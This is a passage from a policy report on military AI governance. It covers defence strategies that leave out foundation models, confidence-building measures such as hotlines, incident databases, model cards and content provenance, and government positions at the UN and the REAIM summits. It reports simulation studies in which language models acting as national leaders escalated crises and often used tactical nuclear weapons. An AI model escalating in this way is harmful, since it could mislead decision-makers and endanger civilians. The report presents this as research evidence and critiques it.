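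The United Nations talks developed in the same way. *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025) describes how states set up an expert group on lethal autonomous weapons in late 2016 and adopted 11 guiding principles in 2019. The group has since worked on a text that sets out what counts as such a weapon. As the 2023 workshop noted, a mandate limited to weapons leaves out generative AI.

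This explanation fits Directive 3000.09 and the American commission's chapter very well, but not India's framework or the 2026 defence strategy, neither of which is about autonomous weapons. Governments can also choose a wider subject, as the UN General Assembly did in resolution 79/239 of December 2024, which is about AI in the military domain as a whole. Even so, Afina and Persi Paoli find that efforts to govern military AI consistently lack specifics on why regulation is needed and how states would carry it out.

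The update of Directive 3000.09 that President Trump ordered in June 2026 could provide better evidence. If officials extend the directive to models that rank targets for a human officer, the focus on weapons was only a habit. If they consider such models and leave them out, they presumably want to keep them separate from weapons policy.

### Contracts and secrecy

Most armed forces buy access to foundation models or download them, so the details may appear in contracts and tenders rather than in defence documents. Mishra and colleagues note that Google, Meta and OpenAI at first banned military use of their models and later dropped the bans. While the bans lasted, ministries had less reason to write rules for products they could not openly buy.

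In several countries, purchasing records are more specific than public strategies, as with the Chinese tenders for DeepSeek and France's agreement with Mistral. Britain has exempted its AI taskforce from standard financial and procedural controls, according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. New systems may therefore reach units well before anyone revises a strategy.

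However, a government that buys models by contract can still write about them, as Hegseth did in his memo. This suggests that contracts don't replace strategy, though they do explain why so much of the detail appears outside strategy documents.

Secrecy is harder to test because it could explain any omission. There are signs of it in both countries. Hegseth refers to classified annexes. In the public version of JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence replaces direct references to other internal policies with "extant internal policy", though it says this does not materially affect the content. A declassified annex that did not mention foundation models would be good evidence against secrecy, as would sworn testimony that no rule existed.

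Some public information also suggests that secrecy does not fully explain these omissions. The Pentagon advertises GenAI.mil, so it has no need to hide its use of language models. The British ministry said that it does not centrally track staff use of AI in policy documents, which suggests that some of the missing information does not exist, even in classified form.

### The lack of an agreed definition

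Officials may also avoid "foundation model" because the term has no agreed definition. Even for "AI", the Ministry of Defence accepts in JSP 936 that no single definition suits every application, and gives a general description instead. It also quotes a definition from British investment law, which it considers clearer but less useful for its own purposes.

Yet the same officials list large language models among the techniques their directive covers, and give examples of uses that are in and out of scope. Hegseth and the British leaders use "frontier" without defining it. Russia defined foundation models in its national strategy, so its defence ministry could have borrowed that definition. The lack of an agreed definition makes documents hard to compare, but there is little sign that it keeps foundation models out of them. Minutes showing that drafters dropped the term because they could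 not define it would be evidence that it does.

### Civil AI laws that exempt defence

Civil AI laws rarely require defence ministries to write rules on foundation models. In an Atlantic Council paper sponsored by the AI company PrimerAI, Cheverton found that the most robust civil frameworks contain exemptions for military and related uses. Defence officials have largely stayed out of the debate about these laws and worked on their own standards. Without the exemptions, ministries would have had to meet an outside deadline for dealing with general-purpose models.

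It is unclear how much the defence exemptions in AI laws matter. Britain has no general AI law, but its defence ministry still wrote duties for language models, so outside pressure is not necessary. A good test would compare countries that exempt defence with countries that do not. If the countries without exemptions left foundation models out of their defence documents just as often, the exemptions could not be the cause. But nearly all of the strictest laws contain an exemption, so few countries are available for the comparison.

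Civil laws can affect which models defence ministries can buy, even when the ministries are exempt. If a legislature made developers of general-purpose models remove certain personal data from their training material, a company would probably not train a second frontier model for one defence ministry. The ministry would receive the same model as civilian customers. Cheverton expects privacy and copyright rules to affect military AI in this way, because they determine what data developers can use.

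A public register could also help an adversary look for weaknesses if it left out a military targeting tool but listed the commercial or open model on which developers built it. Outside military operations, courts could apply civil liability rules to defence users. Cheverton also sees benefits, since ministries can save money by adopting civil technical standards, risk assessments and testing tools instead of inventing their own.

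PrimerAI has an interest in persuading ministries to join the debate on civil law, but the argument does not depend on its sponsorship. An image classifier that a ministry commissions for itself can stay largely within the exemption, whereas a commercial language model comes from a market that civil law regulates. A defence strategy that leaves out foundation models also leaves out the ministry's dependence on that market.

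### Whether the omission matters

One view is that general wording is better because it lasts longer. JSP 936 illustrates AI with a diagram of techniques and calls the diagram "deliberately vague and incomplete". It says that any attempt at completeness would be "futile" and might exclude later inventions. The UK government benefited from broad wording in its 2022 strategy, which already counted natural language processing as part of machine learning.

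The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles are also general. Mishra and colleagues list them as responsibility, equitability, traceability, reliability and governability, and none needs rewording for a language model. Specific terms, by contrast, become dated. Within about three years, officials have used "foundation", "frontier" and "agentic", and American agencies now have to write "Super Intelligence" for all of them.

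The opposing view is that a general principle, such as reliability, can apply to a foundation model but give an official no guidance on what to do about the model. Shoker and colleagues point out that a trained foundation model's abilities are not obvious. New ones often come to light only in safety evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. CSIS warns that an AI system's behaviour can also drift after delivery, so a buyer cannot rely on a single test, as they could when measuring a missile's range.

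Reliance on outside suppliers is another difficulty. Luke Pollard, a British defence minister, told Parliament that a small number of overseas jurisdictions dominate the development of advanced AI, which could put Britain's security and freedom of action at risk, the UK Defence Journal reports. Mishra and colleagues add that national security increasingly depends on the business decisions and ethical standards of a few companies. Smaller states may still benefit, because a licence gives them systems they could never afford to develop. But they need to know what happens if the licence ends, and a principle such as responsibility does not cover that.

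General rules are weakest when many systems share one model. A headquarters might use the same language model in three tools that sort intelligence, draft plans and check those plans for mistakes. If the model tends to misclassify a certain kind of exercise as preparations to attack, all three tools may make the same error, and the staff may take their agreement as confirmation. Testers who examine each tool separately could approve all three if nobody checks whether they share a model.

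Leaving foundation models out of a general defence strategy does little harm if officials deal with them elsewhere, but leaving them out of rules on buying and testing can create a gap. JSP 936 is a sensible compromise because it combines a broad description of AI with duties for particular problems. Staff must state when they have used AI to produce a document or image, and where an AI system advises an operator, they should identify other sources of information. The ministry has to review the directive at least every two years, with the first review of the November 2024 version due in November 2026.

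When a defence document leaves out foundation models, foreign governments cannot tell whether officials have addressed them elsewhere. In a crisis, their planners might have to assume that an untested model is advising the other side.

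## How confidence-building measures for AI would work

A government that cannot tell how much its opponent relies on AI may mistake a software fault for an attack, or the reverse. Confidence-building measures can prevent these mistakes only if governments have reason to believe the information they receive from each other.

### Accidents, inadvertent escalation and unintended conflict

The political scientists Horowitz and Kahn (2021) named three dangers of military AI, and Shoker and colleagues used the same three in their workshop proceedings.

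An accident happens when a system malfunctions or its users cannot control it properly. In 2017 the crew of the American destroyer USS John S. McCain misunderstood the settings of its new touchscreen controls, and ten sailors died in the collision that followed. No AI was involved, but if the destroyer had hit a rival's warship, the rival would have had to work out whether the captain's actions or the touchscreen controls had caused the collision.

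Horowitz and Kahn use "inadvertent escalation" in a narrower sense, for cases in which leaders or operators make a crisis worse by using a system badly. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 civilians. In Shoker and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft, and the crew continued to treat it as one after the system had corrected the error. The commander of a nearby ship, USS Sides, had correctly judged that the aircraft was civilian, but he trusted Aegis over his own judgment and did not pass on his view.

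When nobody can predict what an algorithm will do, states find it hard to signal their intentions, which can lead to unintended conflict. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Horowitz and Paul Scharre, compares machines with soldiers in a disputed area. Soldiers can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while an autonomous system follows its programming even when the situation has changed. In 2021 no AI could interpret such an order. Today's language models can, but they may not follow it reliably in a situation their developers never tested.

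Competition may make all of this more likely. CNAS considered talk of an AI arms race overblown because military spending on AI was still modest. It worried more that each country would cut its testing short for fear that others would deploy first. Hegseth's argument that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" fits this pattern. According to War on the Rocks, the speed of algorithms also creates an incentive to remove people from the nuclear command process.

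AI can also prevent misjudgements. Better intelligence could show both sides how a war would probably end and so remove a reason to start it. Shoker and colleagues agree that accurate information usually helps, but note that sensors able to find every submarine would threaten the missiles a country relies on for retaliation. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) expects psychology and organisational behaviour to matter more than the technology. If so, measures that change what officers know and expect could be more useful than technical fixes.

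### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, tested how five language models behave in a crisis when they act as governments. In each simulation, one model ran all eight fictional countries for 14 turns. Each model went through ten simulations from each of three starting situations. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes in sudden jumps, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

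In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in or withdrew, even under acute pressure, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

These results are weak evidence of how real commanders would behave. A president has advisers, allies and a family who would die in a nuclear war, whereas a model in a game risks nothing and chooses from options that the researchers wrote. Twenty-one games between three models are also a small sample, and other instructions might have produced calmer play. Most importantly, armed forces mostly plan to use language models as advisers, whereas the models in these games made the decisions. To find out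 how a model's advice affects a crisis, researchers would have to compare officers who have it with officers who don't. The simulations still give headquarters a good reason to check whether a model that drafts options leaves out the peaceful ones.

### What a message can change

Suppose a drone crosses a border. The neighbouring government thinks there is a 40% chance that this is the start of an attack and a 60% chance that the drone has malfunctioned. The drone's owner then sends a message saying that it malfunctioned. Assume that owners send this message in 90% of malfunctions, because they want to avoid a war, and in 50% of attacks, because the lie is easy to tell and delays the defence.

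Out of 100 such crossings, 60 would be accidents, and a message would follow 54 of them. The other 40 would be attacks, and a message would follow 20 of those. The neighbour would receive 74 messages, 20 of them from attackers, so when it receives one, its estimate of the chance of an attack should fall from 40% to 20/74, or 27%.

Suppose the owner attaches evidence that only 10% of attackers could fake, such as a flight log that the drone signs cryptographically as it flies. The neighbour would receive such evidence in 54 accidents and 4 attacks, so its estimate of the probability of an attack should fall to 4/58, or about 7%.

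| What the neighbour receives | Share of accidents | Share of attacks | Belief in an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 40% |
| "It was a fault" | 90% | 50% | 27% |
| No message, though one was possible | 10% | 50% | 77% |
| "It was a fault", with evidence | 90% | 10% | 7% |
| No evidence, though it was possible | 10% | 90% | 86% |

If the neighbour would shoot back whenever it thought an attack was more than 20% likely, the evidence would stop it but the plain message would not. The table also shows that once both sides expect a message, silence becomes alarming, so an owner whose communications have failed is worse off than if the two governments had no agreement. An agreement should therefore specify how long the neighbour waits and which second channel it tries.

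The percentages are invented, and no government knows the real ones. The message's value depends on how much more often honest owners send it than attackers do. If attackers learned to send it 90% of the time too, the neighbour's estimate would return to 40%. The neighbour does not have to trust the owner's promise, provided that lying is much harder than telling the truth, which partly answers the objection that states can break their promises.

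However, a flight log shared as evidence could also show a rival how well the drone navigates and how to make it fail. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on this trade-off in arms control, where monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance but may also reveal weaknesses that the other side can exploit. The owner could reveal less by sending only the drone's position and commands for the last few minutes. Engineers from both countries would have to agree on the format beforehand, because the two sides will not negotiate one while a drone is in the air.

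### Who has proposed which measures

The early proposals came from a small group of American scholars. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney argued that Cold War arrangements for sharing information could be one model for managing the risks of competition in AI. In January 2021, CNAS proposed measures ranging from broad ones for military AI to narrow ones for specific risks. One was an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for the air and the sea, which would make it clearer whether a human had intended what a machine did. The same year, the American commission on AI, NSCAI, recommended dialogues with Russia and China. CNAS's *U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* (2023) urged the American and Chinese governments to move beyond unilateral statements to shared measures.

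Horowitz co-wrote three of the proposals from 2020 and 2021, so the number of publications overstates how many people had reached the idea independently.

UNIDIR involved more governments. Its researcher Ioana Puscas wrote a framing paper in 2022 and then a survey of risks, *AI and International Security* (2023), which covers technical failures, miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons. In late May 2024, Puscas presented ten possible measures to officials from all the UN's regional groups, who scored each from 1 to 4 for both political acceptability and expected impact. Where a measure had two versions, the table gives scores for both.

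| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| National AI strategies: commit to writing one / share good practice | 3.7 / 3.6 | 3.3 / 3.2 |
| Safety standards: expert exchanges / a new international forum | 3.1 / 2.8 | 3.3 / 3.1 |
| Legal reviews of AI weapons: publish the method / fund training | 3.0 / 3.3 | 3.3 / 3.4 |
| Talks between armed forces: escalation scenarios / uses other than weapons | 3.4 / 3.3 | 3.5 / 3.4 |
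| Civilian safety research: national support / exchanges between scientists | 3.3 / 3.5 | 2.8 / 3.2 |
| Agreed principles for particular high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Good practice in testing | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Preventing spread and misuse: national controls / expert meetings | 3.3 / 3.5 | 3.3 / 3.4 |
| UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

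The officials rated national strategies, which each government can write alone, as the most acceptable measure. They expected the greatest impact from principles for high-risk uses, which would commit governments politically. Talks between armed forces scored well on both acceptability and impact. Puscas warns that a larger group might have answered differently, and most of the averages are so close together that their exact order means little. The low score for a new UN expert group is a clearer result. Some officials feared it would duplicate existing forums, which small delegations already struggle to staff.

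None of the ten is a hotline, although participants did suggest incident reporting and some way to signal that a system was behaving unexpectedly.

More recent proposals borrow from other fields. A 2025 paper by Romansky, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), draws on the EU's AI Act, which sorts civilian systems by risk, as no international process on military AI yet does. The paper also distinguishes measures about capabilities, such as data exchange and verification, from measures about behaviour, such as hotlines and regular talks. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) draws lessons for military AI from cybersecurity diplomacy, where states have already agreed on points of contact and exchanges of information.

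### The workshop's measures

Shoker and colleagues concentrated on foundation models. Some of their measures are for governments, some for AI companies, and several for both.

#### Hotlines

After an incident, one government or its armed forces would call the other and say who or what had caused it. In calmer times, the two sides could use the same line to explain which actions they would not tolerate. Such calls are more necessary when software takes part in decisions, because the threatened side cannot tell whether a general, an operator or a program chose the action.

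A crisis hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, during the crisis over a Chinese balloon above the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. Some researchers thought the Chinese military saw transparency as a disadvantage and feared it would make brazen behaviour seem normal. Another thought Chinese officers did not want to be blamed for a mistake or to bring bad news to their leaders. Better equipment would not solve either problem. Shoker and colleagues add that, with three major military powers, one of them might exploit a crisis call between the other two.

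Hotlines are still worth having because they are cheap and the other measures depend on them. In the drone example, a plain message over the hotline lowers belief in an attack to 27%. Lowering it to 7% also takes evidence, which the caller has to prepare before the crisis.

#### Incident sharing

Airlines and hospitals report accidents and near misses so that others can avoid them. The workshop proposed a similar database for international security incidents involving foundation models, which might focus on unusual weaknesses and unexpected behaviour. Companies or governments would report what happened, and a trusted third party would collect the reports and check their quality. The system could work like a computer emergency response team.

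Public databases of AI incidents already existed in 2023, but they relied mostly on journalists. One entry was a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, which reportedly made share prices dip. Journalists are unlikely to learn of a model that misread a classified radar image.

The participants could not agree on what counts as an incident. A model found to be capable of helping design a biological weapon is a different problem from a working model that somebody uses to produce spam, and the two may need separate reporting systems. The participants also did not settle why anyone would report incidents. Reporting a fault may lose a company customers or reveal an army's weakness to its enemy. Anonymous reports, encryption and confidentiality agreements help companies more than armies, because a rival's intelligence service may recognise an army's equipment from the description.

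Voluntary reporting can also lapse. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention exchange yearly forms about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but Puscas finds that few submit them consistently. Some lack trained staff, though unwillingness is the larger problem. Others send wrong information because they are short of time or their agencies have not talked to each other, and an honest mistake can look like concealment. An AI incident notice should therefore be short. A first message would need only the time, the place, the type of system and whether anyone ordered the action, and these details would reveal little about how the system works.

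#### Model and system cards

A system card is a developer's description of what an AI system is for, where it fails and the results of red teaming. Outsiders can read the card without getting access to the model or enough detail to copy it. For military use, Shoker and colleagues want the cards to cover the risk that operators trust the system too much.

Such a card could help after an incident. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone as a lethal autonomous weapon used in fighting in Libya, and experts have argued since about what the drone did by itself. If the manufacturer had published which functions worked without an operator, people who trusted it would have had less to argue about.

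Governments would find it difficult to trust what others disclose about their AI systems. Inspectors can count tanks and satellites can photograph missile silos, but Romansky points out that the presence, maturity and purpose of an AI system are much harder to establish, even when it is part of a physical weapon. The same drone can run a different program the next day. Model cards also often describe the base model, while outsiders can usually test only the version the developer has adjusted for the public. A government may want to exaggerate its model's abilities to deter an enemy, or understate them to surprise one.

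Export controls on chips do not solve this problem, because they do not show how a state uses the models it already has.

Romansky answers that exchanges of information can achieve their purpose without verification, especially when they concern behaviour. This is convincing for hotlines and joint exercises, where each side sees what the other does, but less so for a card, which consists entirely of claims. Puscas describes a useful test from a UN expert group on outer space, which advised in 2013 that states ask who should carry out each measure and who could confirm that they had. If a measure concerns a classified military model, nobody outside the government can confirm that it was carried out.

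Cards also go out of date. Puscas notes a similar problem with the forms on biological research, which may become outdated as science advances. Under the Pentagon's 30-day target, every new model would need a new card within weeks.

As a more modest alternative, the workshop suggested that states publish their rules for approving AI instead of facts about the AI itself. A government could name the officials who must approve a risky system, say which systems need their approval, or publish minimum standards for tests. Shoker and colleagues credit the American Directive 3000.09 with some progress here, and Britain's JSP 936 goes further. Neither document reveals anything a rival could attack. A rival cannot check whether officials follow the rules in secret programmes, but auditors, courts and parliaments at home sometimes can, and a public rule makes their criticism easier.

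#### Content provenance

In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling his soldiers to surrender. In future, forgers may hold live conversations in a leader's voice, or release a series of fakes between real events to make a false history believable. A government with only minutes to respond might act on such a fake.

Content provenance means attaching a record of where a picture, recording or text came from and who changed it. C2PA, an industry coalition whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, develops standards for this. One method binds the record to the file cryptographically. Another, watermarking, hides a pattern in the content that a detector can find.

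Watermarks are the weaker method. In 2023 researchers could remove some from images by compressing the file, and paraphrasing removed them from text. Forgers could also add a watermark to a genuine picture to make it look fake. Small developers may lack the money for such tools. A state planning a deception will not label its forgeries, and some states prefer content that nobody can trace to them.

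Shoker and colleagues therefore suggest that states commit to these methods in their own diplomatic and security work, even unilaterally. If a government cryptographically signs every genuine order, speech and video, other governments can treat unsigned ones with suspicion, whether or not the forger cooperates. Signing reveals no secrets, but it fails if an enemy steals the key or a press office forgets to sign a real statement.

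#### Joint red teaming and table-top exercises

Red teaming a foundation model often means finding out what it can do, so participants need little background in machine learning. Diplomats and officers could take part and would learn about the risks first-hand. The workshop's precedent was Locked Shields, a yearly cyber exercise run by a NATO-accredited centre. More than two thousand experts from 32 countries attended in 2022.

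In a table-top exercise, participants talk through an invented crisis, such as the drone on the border. They tell each other how their governments would respond, whom they would call and how long a decision would take. In a real crisis, an hour of silence then looks less threatening, because the other side knows that the ministry always needs an hour.

A lack of trust limits both kinds of exercise. Among rivals, even a simulation can be difficult to organise, and participants may hide their real procedures or come mainly to study the other side. The workshop named the NATO-linked centre and UNIDIR as possible hosts, but Russian officers would be very unlikely to attend an exercise at the first. Unofficial meetings of academics and former officials, known as track 2 diplomacy, are easier to arrange, and officials at Puscas's workshop gave such exchanges one of the highest scores for acceptability.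 However, the participants may not be the people who would handle communication in a crisis.

Two sides could jointly test a publicly available foundation model, so that neither had to reveal its own. The results would not show how a classified system behaves, but both sides would have seen the same failures. If one side later said that its model had misinterpreted an exercise, the other would find that more plausible.

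#### Shared datasets and evaluations

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a chemical weapon. The workshop proposed that the companies share the examples and tests they use for this. A small company that cannot afford many outside experts could then test its model on the same questions as a large one, and governments could compare the results.

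This measure mainly reduces the spread of dangerous knowledge and would do little about a misread radar image or a stray drone. The main participants would be companies, which have less to lose than armed forces because a model can become safer without becoming more capable. Shoker and colleagues argue that companies can therefore share safety research and keep performance research to themselves. In practice, the two are harder to separate when the safety test is a list of questions about weapons, because an attacker can learn from the list what to ask.

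American export rules limit the sharing of some scientific information with foreigners, and many companies avoid the problem by testing only with information the rules don't restrict. Refusals also cover only known dangers. If a model discovered a new toxic compound, no shared dataset would contain it. The workshop recommended starting with public but hard-to-find information while the risk is low. That advice was sensible in 2023 and has become more urgent as models have improved.

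### Who would run them, and UNIDIR's industry framework

Some of these measures need an organisation with staff and money. Participants in the 2023 workshop suggested an international body or new offices in national governments. Two groups independently compared the international body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, a comparison that Shoker and colleagues call potentially problematic. Members that accepted monitoring might get access to shared test facilities and data. This would attract countries with few resources, but the United States and China, whose participation matters most, already have plenty of data.

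Romansky also wants an oversight body and thinks UNIDIR could help to form it. The body would at first collect expertise and give advice. It might later conduct audits, but it would probably never impose penalties. This order is realistic, but without access to military systems, the body would have to rely on what governments and companies chose to tell it.

Companies know most about foundation models because they build them. Khotcholava (2026) writes in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, published by UNIDIR, that companies' design choices shape military AI long before anyone deploys it. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a framework for industry at the REAIM summit in Spain on 4–5 February 2026 (UNIDIR, 2026). According to UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*, the framework will consist of voluntary principles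 and practical guidelines that would give companies a common baseline and show governments what responsible buying looks like. At its launch, the framework was more a programme of work than a finished set of rules, and UNIDIR was still looking for collaborators.

The framework could build confidence between states if suppliers in several countries documented their tests in the same way. A ministry could then tell a rival that its planning software met a standard the rival already knew. The framework could also become the buyer's guideline that participants in UNIDIR's 2025 consultations wanted.

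Satellite operators set a precedent when official talks on transparency in space stalled. They worked out their own best practices, which Puscas calls "unofficial CBMs". But the operators had a strong motive because a collision could destroy their own satellites, while an AI company loses much less when a competitor's model misleads a military commander.

The named contributors are Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation. Others have chosen to stay anonymous, even though the project is meant to increase trust. Companies that contribute do not have to endorse or follow the result. None of the named contributors is Chinese or Russian, so the framework may at first reassure mainly governments that are already on good terms.

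SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) addresses another danger, that companies might shape international rules to suit themselves. Microsoft contributed to the framework and, according to Puscas's 2024 study, helps fund UNIDIR's work on AI. This does not prove undue influence, and guidelines written without industry might be impossible to follow. Governments could reduce the danger by reviewing the framework themselves and writing the parts they want into contracts, which suppliers would have to follow. Even the Pentagon could do this, because its demand for "any lawful use" limits what a supplier may forbid, not what it must test or disclose.

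## Which governments have called for confidence-building measures

Researchers can design confidence-building measures such as hotlines and incident notices, but governments must agree to use them. Since 2023, many governments have endorsed "responsible" military AI. Fewer have asked other states for confidence-building measures, and most of those governments want to exchange documents and experience.

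### Support for responsible AI and calls for confidence-building

A government that endorses responsible AI usually promises to test its own systems, train its operators and keep a person in charge. Rivals learn little from these promises because they can't see the tests. A government that calls for confidence-building measures also asks something of other states.

Use of the term "confidence-building measures" is an unreliable guide to which governments have called for them. A diplomat can use the term without having any particular measure in mind, or ask for talks to prevent miscalculation without using it. The most useful calls name a measure and the states that should adopt it, because others can then check whether those states did.

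### Replies to the UN Secretary-General

Governments set out their views at length in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), a report by UN Secretary-General António Guterres. The General Assembly had asked him to collect views on military AI, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. By the deadline of 11 April 2025, the European Union and 31 UN member states, not including the United States, had replied.

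In the 21 replies from Argentina to Norway, in alphabetical order, five governments call for confidence-building measures by name:

- Chile wants states to exchange information and consult each other on good practices and lessons learned. It also wants countries to adopt national strategies, standards and laws on military AI.
- France wants a single international process that would promote "appropriate confidence-building and risk reduction measures" and help states to exchange best practices. It suggests the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament, as a possible forum.
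- Indonesia wants governments to share their policies and strategies, the lessons they have learned and, "where appropriate", their military AI capabilities.
- Japan considers transparency an important confidence-building measure in itself.
- Norway encourages governments to develop and publish strategies and policy documents on military AI, and wants attention for confidence-building and risk reduction.

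The other ten replies include those of Britain, Russia and South Korea, so five is a minimum for the whole group.

The five governments mostly want states to publish or exchange written policy, which takes little effort and reveals few secrets. None of them asks for a hotline or for notice of incidents. The officials who scored Puscas's ten measures in 2024 also rated national strategies as the most acceptable. Japan and Norway have done what they ask of others. Japan's defence ministry published its AI policy in 2024, and Norway published a defence AI strategy in 2023. Such documents help foreign analysts when there is no crisis, but they would be of little use to a government that has an hour to decide whether a drone has malfunctioned.

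Indonesia's request goes furthest because it covers capabilities, which armed forces most want to hide. But the words "where appropriate" let each government decide what to share, so a state could accept the request and reveal nothing.

Several other governments describe the problem that confidence-building measures address but do not ask for the measures by name. The Netherlands warns that misperceptions may arise when an AI system's analysis differs from what the other side's military intends. Greece fears an arms race marked by "a lack of transparency and mutual suspicion". China wants states to avoid misunderstandings and miscalculations, and to engage in dialogue and exchange. Its more detailed proposals concern testing, domestic law and training, which each country would handle on its own. Mexico asks for transparency and the sharing of best practice. Austria points out that AI could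 help verify arms control agreements by finding tanks or troop movements in satellite images.

Other replies show how hard it would be to agree on a common text. Iran prefers binding agreements to political ones and wants to replace "responsible application" with "peaceful application". Argentina warns against general or premature rules but also calls for "verifiable safeguards". Lithuania does not want excessive restrictions on innovation, especially if irresponsible states refuse to accept any. Egypt wants talks to prioritise command and control and target selection over logistics. Those priorities would suit confidence-building measures, since a fault in targeting software is far more likely to start a conflict than a fault in software that orders spare parts.

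#### A specific request about nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to maintaining human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. In its reply to Guterres, Japan calls on the other nuclear-weapon states to make the same commitment. Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons, supports the principle and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it.

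This request resembles a confidence-building measure more closely than many requests that use the term, although neither government uses it in these passages. The governments specify which states should act and what those states should declare, and anyone can check whether they have declared it. Compliance is much harder to verify because outsiders cannot inspect the software in a nuclear command centre.

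#### What Guterres made of the replies

Guterres lists "transparency and confidence-building measures" as one of eleven priorities that states considered for further talks. In his own conclusions, he encourages states to develop such measures in regional and subregional organisations, which he considers "uniquely equipped" to do so. He also recommends that the General Assembly take steps towards a dedicated process on military AI. He does not propose a particular confidence-building measure.

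### The Political Declaration

At the first REAIM summit, in February 2023, Washington presented its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The declaration calls on armed forces to use AI ethically, lawfully and in ways that strengthen international security, and to keep it within a responsible human chain of command.

Several endorsing governments explained the commitments in their replies to Guterres. Israel, drawing on the Declaration and similar texts, listed legal reviews, careful work by staff, and oversight by senior officials of applications with serious consequences, including weapons. Italy mentioned rigorous testing, steps to reduce unintended bias, and safeguards that detect and avoid unintended consequences. Lithuania said that every military AI capability should have explicit, well-defined uses.

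The commitment in these lists most like a confidence-building measure is to continue discussions with other states on how they deploy and use military AI. Such talks can show each side what the other considers normal. The other commitments concern a government's own programmes, but they could still build confidence if the government published its procedures, as Britain did with JSP 936. The replies mention no hotline or duty to report an incident to another state.

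According to Just Security, the discussions included a plenary meeting and several working groups. Austria and Germany co-chaired the group on oversight, where governments shared best practices. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reported that 47 states had endorsed the Declaration. The final total is probably somewhat higher, since New Zealand joined in 2024 and Israel had recently joined when it wrote to Guterres in April 2025.

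The United States has since suspended its efforts on the Declaration, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, published in July 2026, although the text had considerable support among like-minded states. The other governments can keep testing and reviewing their systems without the United States, but the discussions are more vulnerable because somebody has to organise them. The suspension has therefore weakened the discussions, which were the part of the Declaration that did most to build confidence between states.

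Even when it worked best, the Declaration mainly connected governments that already trusted each other. Austria and Germany, for example, can improve their rules through exchanges, but neither was likely to mistake the other's military exercise for an attack.

### REAIM from The Hague to Nairobi

The REAIM summits have tried to reach a wider group. They include companies, academics and civil society, and the organisers have invited every state except Russia, which they excluded because of its invasion of Ukraine.

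#### The Hague, February 2023

The Netherlands and 57 other countries agreed on a Call to Action at the first summit. The Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) described AI's "extraordinary potential" for armed forces, but also warned of risks that nobody could yet foresee and noted worldwide concern about unreliable systems. It was mainly meant to get governments to take the subject seriously. The Netherlands also launched a Global Commission at the summit to draw up recommendations for governments and others.

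#### Seoul, September 2024

The second summit produced the Blueprint for Action, which contains the clearest call for confidence-building in the REAIM process. According to Italy's reply to Guterres, the Blueprint calls on states to commit to further discussions and to develop legal review procedures, "trust- and confidence-building measures" and risk-reduction measures. It also treats the exchange of information and good practices as crucial.

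That wording puts confidence-building on the agenda but leaves the choice of measures to later talks. It may have been the most that such a varied group could accept. But a request for "measures" is of little practical use to military staff until someone specifies details such as whom to call or what to publish.

#### A Coruña, February 2026

The third summit took place in Spain on 4–5 February 2026. Pandey (2026), in *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*, reported that only 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed the outcome document. That is 41%, slightly more than the "around a third" reported in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The 35 endorsements are also far fewer than the 58 in 2023, although the texts differ and some governments may have signed after the summit.

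Neither the United States nor China signed. Delegates told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, that tensions between Washington and its European allies also made some other countries reluctant to sign joint agreements, because those countries did not know what transatlantic relations would look like in a few months. This suggests that some refusals had little to do with the text.

Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* cites a commentator, Jin, on why China declined. In Jin's view, Beijing doubted vague principles such as "responsible use", saw no mechanism to balance the advantages of countries that developed the technology early, and feared that the framework would entrench Western dominance. This explanation is not official, but it is consistent with China's reply to Guterres, which asks the major powers not to seek absolute military superiority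 through AI.

The outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, stresses regional help with capacity-building. Such help can prepare governments for confidence-building, because a government needs a policy before it can share one, but it does not by itself improve communication between rivals.

#### Nairobi, April 2027

In June 2026, Kenya announced that it would host a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027, although some observers had expected the one in A Coruña to be the last. Just Security says the Nairobi summit could give countries of the global south more access to the companies that develop the technology.

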